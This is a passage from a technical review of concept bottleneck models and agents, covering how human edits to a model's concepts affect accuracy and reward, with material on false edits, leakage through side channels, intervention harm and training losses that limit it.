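*Measuring What Matters* also shows that editing a concept has no effect if the model doesn't use it. The detector was no better than guessing at whether a robot had knees, so the researchers forced the model to give that concept no weight. This made the model more accurate before any edits, but correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 percentage points. The same corrections added about 8 points to the unconstrained model, which ended up more accurate.

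Earlier experiments in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* fit this pattern. In artificial data with no hidden concepts, correcting every concept reduced the error to zero. With half of the concepts hidden, correcting the rest left an error of about 13%. With real photographs, correcting every concept left an error of about 29% for skin conditions and none for birds. The bird result is partly an artefact, because all birds of a species have the same concept labels in that dataset.

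### False edits

The overseer can make the ring agent stay in state 1 by setting "divisible by 3" to yes. She can also send the hospital robot around the ward by setting "the door is locked" to yes. Both edits produce the action she wants but make the description false. A nurse who reads the robot's log may go to unlock a door that is already open. If the designers later retrain the detector on the overseer's edits, it will learn to report that doors are locked where people are asleep.

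False edits also require more knowledge than truthful ones. The overseer can make a truthful edit just by looking at the situation, but to make a false one she has to know which action she wants and which description leads to it. The agent in the key-and-door game has 11 concepts and so 2,048 possible descriptions. Many of these can't occur in the game, such as one in which the agent faces two directions at once, and nobody can be sure what the policy does when given an impossible description.

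Even then, she can only get actions that the policy takes for some description. The ring agent with "divisible by 3" stays put when the answer is yes and moves left when it is no, so no edit will make it move right. She would also have to repeat the edit at every step. If she already knows the right action and the system lets her choose it directly, doing so is simpler and leaves the description intact.

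People can make false edits by accident. In the bird photographs, researchers often treat "not visible" as "no", so a black tern whose wings are hidden gets the value "no" for "black wings". *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* tested the effect of this by editing only photographs in which the detector had already got every concept right. The edits raised the error to more than seven times its original level.

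Labels shared by a whole species can also be false for an individual bird. For example, a black tern with white underparts is labeled as having black underparts, so a person who correctly enters "white" may push the model away from the right species.

Some tests go further and use the correct answer to choose the edit. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes classifiers that caption a picture and then classify the caption. In a test of "human intervention", a program added the most typical concept of the correct class to each caption, and accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points. This shows that the classifier responds to its captions, but not that a person could correct it without already knowing the class.

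### What the theorem on edits proves

Raman and colleagues have a theorem about edits, which they interpret as showing that policies with more decision-relevant concepts benefit more from the same human effort. Write V(c, δ) for the average reward of the best policy that uses concept set c when the detectors have accuracies δ. An edit raises the accuracy of a concept to 1. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

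- With perfect detectors, a smaller abstraction error never means a lower reward: if ε(c) ≤ ε(c′), then V(c, 1) ≥ V(c′, 1).
- Lower accuracy never changes the ranking: if V(c, δ) ≥ V(c′, δ), then V(c, δ′) ≥ V(c′, δ′) for all accuracies δ′ ≤ δ.

The perfect-detector and ranking assumptions together imply that if ε(c) ≤ ε(c′), then V(c, δ) ≥ V(c′, δ) whatever share of the concepts the overseer has edited. The perfect-detector assumption makes c at least as good as c′ when all values are correct, and the ranking assumption preserves that order at every lower accuracy.

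Most of the conclusion is therefore contained in the assumptions. The theorem also doesn't compare how much the two agents gain from edits. If one agent's score rises from 80 to 82 and another's from 50 to 75, the first stays ahead, as the theorem requires, but the second gains far more. Raman and colleagues note that the ranking assumption holds if reward is the sum of one term for the concept set and another for accuracy. In that case, the same improvement in accuracy adds the same reward for every concept set.

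Neither assumption holds in general. The ring and the trader have already shown this for the assumption about perfect detectors. The stairwell light with two switches is a counterexample to the ranking assumption. Suppose an alternative concept, "someone is on the stairs", matches the state of the light 90% of the time, and all detector errors are independent. The agent then judges correctly whether the light is on with these frequencies:

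| Detector accuracy | Both switches | "Someone is on the stairs" |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 74.5% | 78% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% |

With the two switches, the agent is right when both readings are right or both are wrong. If the detectors are 85% accurate, the agent is right less often with the switches than with the single concept. If the readings are perfect, it is right more often with the switches. Raman and colleagues say that independent errors are enough for the ranking assumption to hold, but the errors here are independent and the ranking still changes.

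In this example, edits help the agent with the better concepts more, by 25.5 percentage points compared with 12 for the other agent. This is the effect Raman and colleagues have in mind, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. A designer should choose the switches if they expect an overseer to correct most readings, and the other concept if they expect no corrections.

The theorem also assumes the best policy for each level of accuracy, but a real policy doesn't adapt when someone starts correcting its concepts. This mattered in Koh and colleagues' x-ray experiments, where the model trained on true concept values did slightly worse than the others without edits but better once all ten concepts were correct. Raman and colleagues train their policies on the detectors' output, so their agents may stay below the ceiling even when every concept value is correct.

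### Edits in games

To test edits in practice, Raman and colleagues deliberately weakened most of their agents so that there would be something to correct. In MiniGrid, Pong and Boxing, the detectors made one pass through the training data instead of 25, and the policies trained for fewer steps. The CartPole agents kept their normal training. A program then made a random half of each agent's concepts perfectly accurate. The agents with concepts chosen by DRS ended ahead of all the alternatives:

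| Environment | DRS's lead after the edits |
|---|---|
| CartPole | 40% |
| MiniGrid | 87% |
| Pong | 4% |
| Boxing | 0.5% |

The leads in CartPole and MiniGrid are large, while the one in Boxing is negligible. But all four figures compare rewards after the edits, so an agent that started ahead could finish ahead even if the edits didn't improve its reward.

In CartPole, edits seem to have raised the best alternative's reward more than DRS's, according to a rough estimate from the published figures. Making half of the concepts perfect raised DRS's reward by 7% and left it 40% ahead of the best alternative. Without edits, DRS was at least 58% ahead in the main comparison, which seems to have used the same kind of agents. If the alternative started at 100 and DRS at 158, the edits raised DRS to about 169 and the alternative to about 121.

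With three quarters of the concepts perfect, DRS's reward was 30% higher than without edits, and it led the alternative by 73%. By the same arithmetic, DRS gained about 47 points of reward and the alternative about 19. The number of edits may affect which agent benefits more. These estimates are very uncertain because CartPole is a noisy game and its agents have only three concepts.

DRS-log, the version that takes detector accuracy into account, sometimes did worse than DRS after edits. Raman and colleagues explain that DRS-log chooses concepts based on how accurate the detectors were before the edits. For example, it might fill a slot with "the cell to the right is free" as a backup for "the door is open". Once an overseer ensures that the door concept is correct, the backup is redundant, and another concept would have been more useful.

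The overseer in these tests was a program that worked without errors or fatigue. A full game of CartPole has 500 steps, so correcting half of three concepts at every step means supplying about 750 values.

### Edits in a team of robots

Zabounidis and colleagues had already tested edits in a sequential task in 2023. In their game of tag, a team of defenders tries to keep attackers away from a goal. Besides tagging range and the attackers' strategy, the concepts cover which attacker to pursue (the target) and the orientation and position of each attacker. A program corrected all wrong values at every step:

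| Game | Win rate without edits | Win rate with edits |
|---|---|---|
| simulation, 2 against 2 | 83% | 84% |
| simulation, 3 against 3 | 74% | 80% |
| simulation, 5 against 5 | 78% | 86% |
| real robots, 2 against 2 | 25% | 95% |

In simulation, the detectors were already good, so edits added little. The detectors failed on the real robots, which moved differently from the simulated ones. The policy still worked once it received correct values, so most of the errors must have come from the detectors, and truthful edits can repair errors of that kind.

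A second type of agent had no concepts for orientation and position and passed other information to its policy through an unlabelled side channel. On the real robots, its win rate was 10% without edits and 0% with them. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the missing concepts, without which the program couldn't correct the agent's errors about orientation and position.

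They also tried editing only some of the concepts of the agent that had them all:

| Concepts edited on the real robots | Win rate |
|---|---|
| none | 25% |
| range, strategy and target | 20% |
| orientation and position | 80% |
| all except strategy | 60% |
| all | 95% |

Editing range and target as well as orientation and position seems to have made the team worse, with a drop from 80% to 60%. Each figure comes from only about 20 games, so the drop could be due to chance. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that the extra edits made the strategy concept less accurate.

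A policy that has learned to use a concept can perform worse when the concept's value is wrong, even if it could have done almost as well without the concept. In simulated two-against-two games, agents trained without the strategy concept won 80% of the time, compared with 83% for agents that had it. But on the real robots, the detector got the strategy wrong about half the time. The team won 60% of its games when the program corrected everything except the strategy, and 95% when it corrected the strategy too. If the designers had left the strategy concept out before training, the overseer would not have had to correct it.

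### Edits by people

Few studies have involved real people. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues describe two in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025). They believe these are the first to let people edit a standard concept model while working with it on a task. In one, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed skin conditions from ten pictures. In the other, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a model that suggested whether to take another card, stop or surrender. Some participants could move a slider for each concept and watch the model's suggestion change.

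Many chose not to. Seven of the 12 dermatology participants made any edits, as did 23 of the 52 Blackjack players who had sliders. Most of their edits didn't change the model's answer:

| | Dermatology | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| edits made | 93 | 243 |
| apparent corrections | 48 | 83 |
| other edits, often to see how the model reacts | 45 | 160 |
| edits that changed the model's answer | 14 | 29 |

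The edits mostly made the concept values more accurate, but the model's answers usually got no better and sometimes got worse. The exception was a Blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made inaccurate by training it on cards with a different design. The participants' own final decisions didn't improve significantly. In dermatology, participants who made edits were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't.

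Furby and colleagues conclude that people and models rely on different concepts. The skin model's concepts may also have limited how much error edits could correct. The model used only 22 of the dataset's 48 concepts, and *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* found that a large error remained on the same dataset even with perfect edits. The dermatology study is also too small to rule out a modest benefit from edits.

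Edits may help people judge how far to trust a model. Dermatology participants who made no edits agreed with the model 82% of the time, although it was right about only 70% of the pictures. Those who made edits agreed with its first answer 66% of the time. But participants chose whether to edit, so those who already doubted the model may have been more likely to do so. In Blackjack, by contrast, players who made edits agreed with the model more often but did not play significantly better.

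In an earlier study by Furby and colleagues, people edited the concepts in their own profiles in a document recommendation system, and its recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate. These people were correcting statements about their own interests, which they can identify more accurately than any detector can.

The Blackjack study seems to be the closest test so far of a human overseeing a concept-based agent. However, its model learned the best moves from labelled examples rather than from reward, and the players made the moves themselves. The study therefore doesn't show whether a person can keep an agent behaving well by correcting its concepts as it acts.

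### Which concept to edit first

A person who can't check every concept needs to know which ones to check. In an early study, Koh and colleagues found that correcting just two of the ten concepts for a knee x-ray reduced the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a bird classifier with 112 concepts. Halving the model's error took 43 edits per photograph with randomly chosen concepts, but 12 when editing started with the concept whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5, the one the detector was least sure about. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*.

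Editing the least certain concepts first has a smaller advantage over random order when a person edits related concepts together, such as all the wing colours. Halving the error took edits to 11 of the 28 groups of bird concepts in random order, and 7 when the least certain groups came first.

Starting with the least certain concept can waste edits on concepts that don't affect the decision. Suppose the trader's detectors give a probability of 0.55 that it is market day and 0.8 that it is raining. She is less sure about market day, but correcting it never changes what she should sell. There is a 20% chance that it isn't raining, in which case correcting the other concept would make her switch from umbrellas to ice cream. A better rule therefore scores each concept by how much its correction is likely to change the output:

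score = (1 − p) × (change if the value is no) + p × (change if the value is yes),

where p is the detector's probability that the concept is true. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, this rule worked best for skin conditions, though its lead over random choice was smaller than the lead of the uncertainty rule for birds.

*Measuring What Matters* uses a similar rule, which asks for an edit only if it has a high enough chance of changing the answer. The researchers tried it on the fictional robots with three simulated overseers. One was always right, one was right 80% of the time on every concept, and one was a language model that looked at the picture. With the oracle concepts, the standard concept model had these accuracies:

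| Most edits per robot | Always right | 80% right | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| 1 | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| 3 | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| 7 (all) | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

One perfect edit helped almost as much as seven, because most of the detector's harmful errors were about the robots' knees. With an overseer who was right 80% of the time, more edits made the results worse. An edit improves a concept only if the overseer is more accurate than the detector on that concept, and the detectors were probably more than 80% accurate on most of the other body parts.

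The language model was also right about 80% of the time on average, but it could only guess about the knees. Swapping its answers about the knees with those of the other imperfect overseer also swapped the benefits. An overseer's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful its edits will be.

Which concepts to correct can also depend on how they combine. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares ways of ranking concepts for correction in each case, using restaurant reviews among other data. A ranking that treated each concept's influence separately did worse than random choice, while one based on small decision trees, which can represent combinations, did better. The stairwell light shows why this might happen. If the reading of one switch is certain, correcting the reading of the other settles whether the light is on.

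An agent's overseer also has to choose when to edit. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, sharing a budget of edits across many photographs worked better than allowing the same number for each, because the hard ones could get more. Similarly, the taxi's overseer could ignore the passenger's destination until the pickup, then check it carefully. None of these experiments tested the timing of edits in a sequential task.

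### Letting one edit change several concepts

Another way to save effort is to update related concepts automatically. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) does this with an additional network. Hoffmann and colleagues instead estimate how the concept scores vary together. When a person changes the score of concept i, the expected score of concept j changes by

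(covariance of i and j / variance of i) × (change in i).

If the covariance is 0.8 and the variance is 1, lowering the score for "the door is open" by 5 also lowers the score for "the cell to the right is free" by 4. The person then makes one edit instead of two.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested automatic updates on the bird photographs, editing the least certain concepts first. The updates raised accuracy from 95.5% to 96.8%, averaged over every number of edits from none to all 112. The order of the edits mattered more, since choosing concepts at random without automatic updates gave an average of 89.3%.

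Automatic updates rely on concepts varying together as they did in training. In Pong, if an overseer corrected the ball's height, an update would also change the described position of the opponent's paddle. That change would be wrong in a game where the opponent stands still.

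## Letting information past the concepts

No truthful edit can separate two situations that share a concept description, so the missing information has to reach the policy some other way. A designer can add the missing concept if she knows what it is and has the labels to train a detector for it. If not, she often adds a side channel, an unlabelled part of the representation that goes to the policy along with the concepts:

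action = π(g(s), z(s)).

As before, g(s) is the concept vector. The side channel z(s) is a list of numbers trained to carry any information that improves the agent's decisions. The agent can now act differently in two states with the same concept values. But the numbers in z(s) have no names, so an overseer can't interpret or correct them.

Nearly all the research on side channels concerns classifiers, which predict a label instead of choosing an action.

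### Complete and incomplete concept sets

The entropy of a label Y measures how uncertain it is:

H(Y) = −Σ p log₂ p,

summed over the possible labels, where p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label that is certain has an entropy of 0. H(Y | C) is the average entropy that remains once someone knows the concept values C. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, call a concept set incomplete if H(Y | C) is above zero. A complete set therefore leaves no uncertainty about the label.

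If the label is the optimal action, with ties broken by a fixed rule, completeness is the same as action separation. H(Y | C) is then the lowest average loss, in bits, that a student can reach when copying the optimal policy from the concepts alone. This loss is zero only with action separation. For the trader, knowing whether it is raining leaves 0 bits of uncertainty about what to sell, while knowing whether it is market day leaves 1 bit.

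Because H(Y | C) is an average, a nearly complete set of concepts can still miss an important distinction. Suppose the commuter's concepts leave out whether the cycle path is flooded. When her battery is full, she should ride on 99 mornings in 100, so the omission leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about what she should do on those mornings. But when the path is flooded, riding through the water would ruin her battery.

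Espinosa Zarlenga uses a slightly different definition. He calls a set of concepts C complete if the conditional mutual information I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, meaning that once the concepts are known, also knowing the raw input X barely reduces uncertainty about the label Y. A set can therefore be complete even if the label remains uncertain. The two definitions agree for optimal actions, because the full state always determines the action.

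### Leakage and the case against it

Information can get past the concepts even without a side channel, if the policy receives unrounded scores. Suppose the trader's only concept is "it is market day", and its detector gives these scores:

| Day | Score | Rounded | Best product |
|---|---|---|---|
| rainy market day | 0.9 | yes | umbrellas |
| dry market day | 0.8 | yes | ice cream |
| rainy ordinary day | 0.2 | no | umbrellas |
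| dry ordinary day | 0.1 | no | ice cream |

The detector is right every time, but its exact scores also reveal the weather. This is called leakage, which means that the concept representation contains information beyond what the named concepts mean. If an overseer sets the score to 1 on a dry market day to confirm that it is market day, she erases the information about the weather. The closest score the policy has learned is 0.9, so it will probably pick umbrellas.

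Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much each concept leaks about the label:

leakage = max(0, (I(ĉ; Y) − I(c; Y)) / H(Y)),

where ĉ is the detector's score and c is the true value. In the trader's case, the true value gives no information about the best product and the score gives the full 1 bit, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. A second measure captures what each score reveals about the other concepts.

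Leakage can be completely invisible in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two classifiers on pictures of coloured shapes, giving the concept labels ten times as much weight in one as in the other. Both got practically every concept and label right. When the researchers replaced the concept scores with exact zeros and ones, the classifier with more weight on the concept labels stayed accurate, but the other's accuracy dropped to about 33%. Since hardly any of the concept predictions had been wrong, the second classifier must have relied on the precise values of the scores.

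Their main worry is the use of these models in medicine. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy image, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If the image contains clues about this, training can encode them in the aggressiveness score. A doctor who corrects that score also unknowingly changes what the model infers about the spread.

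Incomplete concept sets make leakage more likely. Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets and trained models with three different weights on the concept labels. Leakage was higher than with the full sets in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and a higher weight generally didn't prevent it. A complete set can also leak if the part of the model that turns concepts into a label is too simple. In the stairwell example, no weighted sum of the two switches shows whether the light is on, so training could push the answer into one of the switch scores.

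They conclude that if nobody can supply the missing concepts, the task doesn't suit a concept-based model. They mention side channels as a possible solution, but warn that a model may rely on one so heavily that it works like an ordinary network.

Raman and colleagues' agents may also leak information, since their policies receive unrounded scores. Their detectors learn only from concept labels, so training does not favor scores that encode the best action. But editing a score would still erase any useful detail in it, such as the ball's exact height in Pong.

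### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is often necessary. If real concept sets are usually incomplete, a model that uses only the concepts will be inaccurate, and few people will want to use it. He proposes allowing leakage but controlling where the information goes. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions.

The first condition, sufficiency, requires the side channel to contain everything the input reveals about the label beyond the concepts:

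I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

Here Z stands for the side channel. If the trader's only concept is "it is market day", her side channel has to show whether it is raining.

Localisation requires the information about each concept to be in the entry that an overseer would edit. Suppose the agent in the key-and-door game has a side channel that contains its own copy of "the door is open". The policy could then ignore the named entry, and editing it would do nothing. In symbols, the condition is

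I(Y; Ĉᵢ | Z, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ),

where Ĉᵢ is the detector's value for concept i, Cᵢ is the true value, and the subscript −i means all the other concepts. The entry should add as much to what the model already has as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

To achieve sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an endpoint loss to training. This is the model's error on the label after a program has corrected every concept. The lowest value it can reach is the uncertainty left by the true concepts and the side channel together:

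H(Y | C, Z) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; Z | C).

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so lowering the loss requires raising the second term, which is the information that sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that edits do not change the side channel and that the final part of the network is flexible enough.

The endpoint loss doesn't directly enforce localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that localisation follows because networks tend to learn simple solutions. If training keeps writing the true value of a concept into the same entry, using that entry is simpler than learning a second copy elsewhere. To test this, he picked 22 internal numbers in an ordinary network and trained the network with the endpoint loss, but without teaching it to predict any concepts. The 22 numbers still came to track the concepts moderately well.

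His main example uses bird photographs with 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A strict model, which predicts the species from those 22 alone, was right 47.6% of the time. A model that added a side channel of 500 numbers and was trained with the endpoint loss was right 73.3% of the time. It detected the concepts about as well as the strict model, and correcting them raised its accuracy further. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the strict model was with all 22 concepts correct. Without the endpoint loss, correcting the concepts hardly helped the model with the side channel.

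He also compared how the two models use the concepts by listing the five inputs with the largest weights in each model for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as for two strict models trained from different random starts (4.5). Without the endpoint loss, the overlap was only 2.0. This is good evidence that the two models use the concepts similarly, but 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The accuracy gap of 26 percentage points reflects how much the model depends on information that nobody can read.

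Better results after edits don't prove that a model uses the concepts as people understand them, either. Parisini and colleagues show this for models that represent each concept by two lists of numbers, one for yes and one for no, and let an edit choose between them. If training includes corrections, the network can learn to put better clues about the label into whichever list matches the concept's true value. A correct edit then helps partly because it selects the list with the better clues. This happened in two of five datasets, including the bird dataset.

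Sufficiency also concerns only information that helps predict the label. Under the hospital robot's original reward, the best route doesn't depend on whether the patients are asleep, so a side channel could fully meet the condition without containing that fact. If the reward penalized waking patients, the side channel could carry the fact and the robot would take the better route, but the overseer still couldn't correct a mistake about whether they were asleep.

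### How a correct edit can do harm

Espinosa Zarlenga notes that his two conditions can't make a model editable by themselves, because that also depends on how the model uses its representation. Verghese and colleagues, with Espinosa Zarlenga as a co-author, prove how badly an edit can go wrong even when the conditions nearly hold. They define the intervention harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

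harm(S) = average error after correcting S − average error before.

The side channel keeps its old values throughout. Harm above zero means that true information has made the model worse.

The hospital robot can illustrate the proof. Suppose the robot now loses 100 points for waking patients, so it should drive through the ward only if the door is unlocked and the patients are awake. The only named concept is "the door is locked". The side channel stores whether the answer to "are the patients asleep?" matches the detector's output for "the door is locked". The policy can combine this with the detector's output to work out whether the patients are asleep.

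One night the door is unlocked and the patients are asleep, but the detector wrongly reports a locked door:

| | "The door is locked" | Side channel | What the policy infers | Route | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the edit | yes (wrong) | same | patients asleep | around the ward | 6 |
| after the edit | no (right) | same | patients awake | through the ward | −92 |

The side channel had recorded "same" because both answers were yes. Once the overseer corrects the answer about the door to no, "same" implies that the other answer is also no, meaning that the patients are awake. Her correction of a harmless mistake therefore causes a serious one, and the harm grows with the penalty for waking patients.

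In the proof, C and U are two independent coin flips with values 0 and 1, and the label is Y = C + bU. The model has a named concept for C but not for U. Its detector for C is wrong with probability p, and the side channel stores whether the detector's value equals U. Before the edit, the model always gets U right and is off by 1 whenever the detector is wrong, so its average squared error is p. After the edit, it gets C right but gets U wrong wherever the detector had been wrong. In those cases it is off by b, so its average squared error is b²p.

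With p = 0.01 and b = 100, correcting the concept raises the error from 0.01 to 100. Localisation holds exactly, and sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits out of 1. Lowering p makes the shortfall arbitrarily small, and a large enough b still makes the harm arbitrarily large.

The result depends on labels that can be arbitrarily large. The model is wrong equally often before and after the edit, but its mistakes get bigger. If the policy uses rounded values, a truthful edit changes something only where the detector was wrong. The average harm therefore can't exceed the share of wrong readings times the largest loss that a single edit can cause. With 1% wrong readings, the robot would lose at most about 1 point per trip on average, although it would still wake some patients.

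The proof also doesn't show that networks tend to learn such a code. Storing U directly would be simpler and would give a lower endpoint loss, because the model would then make no errors once C was correct. The theorem is therefore a much stronger argument against relying on sufficiency and localisation alone than against training with the endpoint loss.

### When only some concepts are correct

The endpoint loss has a different gap. It measures the error after someone has corrected every concept, but a person with 50 concepts in front of her will usually correct a few. Even a complete concept set can do badly in between. Suppose the detectors for the two stairwell switches are each wrong 15% of the time and always make their mistakes together:

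| Switches corrected | Agent is right about the light |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| one | 85% |
| both | 100% |

The light is on when exactly one switch is up, so misreading both switches still gives the right answer, but correcting only one of those readings makes it wrong. Ordinary training covers only the case with no corrections, and the endpoint loss covers only the case with both readings corrected, so neither penalises the drop to 85% after one correction.

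Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonicity loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the error grow:

monotonicity loss = average of max(0, error with S and i corrected − error with S corrected).

S is a random set of concepts that a program has already corrected, and i is the next concept to correct. There are too many combinations to check them all, so training samples five correction steps for each batch of examples. These range from the first correction to the last.

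This loss can change the side channel and the final part of the network but not the concept detector. If it also changed the detector, the network could reduce the penalty by distorting its concept predictions. In experiments with artificial data, removing this restriction significantly increased concept errors.

The artificial data had five named concepts and up to 15 hidden ones. The experiment covered all 120 orders in which the five named concepts can be corrected. With neither loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. The endpoint loss removed the harm from correcting all five concepts but not the harm partway through. Adding the monotonicity loss cut the largest harm partway through by up to 99.7%.

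They then turned to bird photographs and chose 80 different sets of 50 concepts from the full 312. For each set, they trained one model with neither loss, one with the endpoint loss and one with both, all with a side channel of 32 numbers. A program corrected the concepts in 512 random orders, the same ones for all three models:

| | Endpoint loss alone | Both losses |
|---|---|---|
| orders that passed through a harmful state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
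| largest harm along the way | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| species identified correctly, before edits | 78.2% | 78.1% |

The monotonicity loss had almost no cost in accuracy, and both models were slightly more accurate than the one with neither loss (77.9%).

Verghese and colleagues count a state as harmful if the average error rises by more than 0.00000001, so the 91.2% can include states that do almost no harm. They measure error by the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right species. A harm of 0.0054 means that this probability falls by about half a percent of its value, in a geometric average over the test photographs. With neither loss, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the probability by about 2%. Even when the average harm is this small, predictions for a few photographs could get much worse.

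Corrections didn't help much either. With the endpoint loss alone, correcting all 50 concepts raised the probability of the right species by only about 0.2%, so these models seem to rely mostly on the side channel. The kind of concept label may also matter. Espinosa Zarlenga's bird labels are the same for every bird of a species, so a correction gives the model a lot of information about the species. Here, crowdworkers labelled individual photographs, so some corrections probably replaced a right value with a wrong one.

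The monotonicity loss doesn't distinguish a model that uses corrections well from one that ignores them, because edits can't do harm if the concepts have no influence. A designer who trains with this loss should therefore also check how much the edits improve the results.

Harm increased with incompleteness. The researchers gave a simple classifier the true values of the 50 concepts and measured incompleteness as the share of uncertainty about the species that remained. This ranged from 60% to 86%, so none of the sets was close to complete. With less complete sets, harmful correction orders were more common and harm after all 50 corrections was greater. The relationship was statistically clear but modest. It was weakest for the largest harm during the corrections, which didn't increase with incompleteness in the artificial data.

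### Updating the side channel, or squeezing the concepts

In the proof, an edit does harm because the side channel stays fixed while the concept changes. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the edit change both. Their model learns how the concepts and the side channel vary together, and when someone corrects a concept, it shifts the side channel to the values that usually go with the correction. Hoffmann and colleagues' automatic updates adjust other named concepts in the same way. On several incomplete benchmarks, Marcou and colleagues' models predicted labels more accurately than competing ones, and edits still worked.

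Such an update depends on a correlation between the detector's value and the side channel. In Verghese and colleagues' proof, the two are statistically independent, so a rule that used the same correlations for every input would leave the side channel unchanged and do the same harm. The update also makes the system harder to oversee in one respect, because the overseer changes numbers whose meaning she doesn't know.

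Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, instead try to remove the extra information. Their training objective rewards concepts that predict the label and penalises I(X; C), the amount of information the concept representation contains about the input. On pictures of birds, this raised the accuracy of all seven types of concept model they tested, by 0.4 to 4.7 percentage points. On pictures of animals, the results were mixed.

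They also report less leakage and more predictable edits. Reducing leakage is useful when the named concepts are enough and the scores contain irrelevant details. But if a concept is missing, a stricter penalty removes the only way its information could reach the decision.

### Adding a concept at run time

Unlike a side channel, which gives the model information that the overseer can't express, *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets the overseer give the model information beyond its set of concepts. It replaces the final part of a concept model with a language model, which reads the names of the detected concepts as text. An ordinary concept classifier first proposes a few possible labels. The language model then chooses among them, using some worked examples and a description of each candidate.

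A user can write a sentence that corrects a concept or adds information that was never on the concept list. In one example, the model mistakes a crested auklet for a rhinoceros auklet. The user adds that the bird has a forward-arching feather on its head, which is not one of the 112 concepts, and the model changes its answer to the right species. This requires no retraining, because the language model has already learned to associate such a feather with crested auklets.

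To measure the effect, He and colleagues trained bird classifiers on part of the concept list and then added the remaining concepts, 14 at a time. Starting from 56 concepts, accuracy rose with each step:

| Concepts available | Species identified correctly |
|---|---|
| 56 | 62.0% |
| 70 | 68.5% |
| 84 | 72.9% |
| 98 | 76.9% |
| 112 | 80.5% |

The final figure is close to the 79.7% accuracy of a model that had detectors for all 112 concepts from the start. But a program took the added values from the species-wide labels, so a real user would probably do worse. In another test, the program added a Wikipedia description of the correct species with its name removed, and accuracy rose from 79.7% to 94.5%. This result is unsurprising, as He and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that the model can use new information, but not whether a person who doesn't know the species could supply it.

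A model that started with 98 concepts reached 91.2% after one addition of 14, compared with 80.5% for the model that started with 56. One likely reason is that the language model can only choose among the labels the first classifier proposes. If a classifier with too few concepts has already ruled out the right species, adding a concept won't let the language model choose it.

An agent with five possible actions could avoid this by always considering all five. The hospital robot's overseer could then type "the patients are asleep", and a language model might choose the longer route even though the robot's reward didn't depend on sleep. This would give her a truthful way to change the route, which an edit to "the door is locked" can't.

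The robot has no detector for sleeping patients, so she would still have to notice them herself and type the sentence on every trip. Speed could also be a problem. The smaller language model used by He and colleagues took about 3.3 seconds per picture, which is fine for choosing a route through a hospital but far too slow for Pong. The effect of a new concept also depends on what the language model has already learned about it, so in an unfamiliar game the model may not be able to infer what a new fact implies.

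### Evidence from agents

The closest test of a side channel in a sequential task is Zabounidis and colleagues' game of tag, where edits didn't help the agent whose side channel replaced some of its concepts. That test predates the endpoint and monotonicity losses, and neither loss seems to have been tested in a sequential task in published work. Raman and colleagues tested edits in several games, but their agents have no side channel. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes edits to a world model, a network that predicts what an agent will see next. Switching the concept "moka pot" off and "pan" on made the moka pots fade from the predicted picture and a pan appear, but the example doesn't measure whether edits improve an agent's actions.

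The harm could be worse for agents than for classifiers. A bad edit to a bird's wing colour affects one answer, but one to an agent's concepts also changes which states the agent reaches next. Some of these states may not have been covered in training, and the side channel's numbers are least reliable there. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can severely weaken edits when the inputs differ from those in training, as they did for the real robots in the game of tag.

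A researcher could test this with little effort in the key-and-door game. They could remove every concept that separates an open door from a closed one, add a side channel, and train the agent to copy a good policy, using that policy's actions as labels for the two losses. The game's source code supplies the true concept values, so a program could correct the remaining concepts in many different orders while the agent plays. The researcher could then compare the total reward per game with and without each loss.
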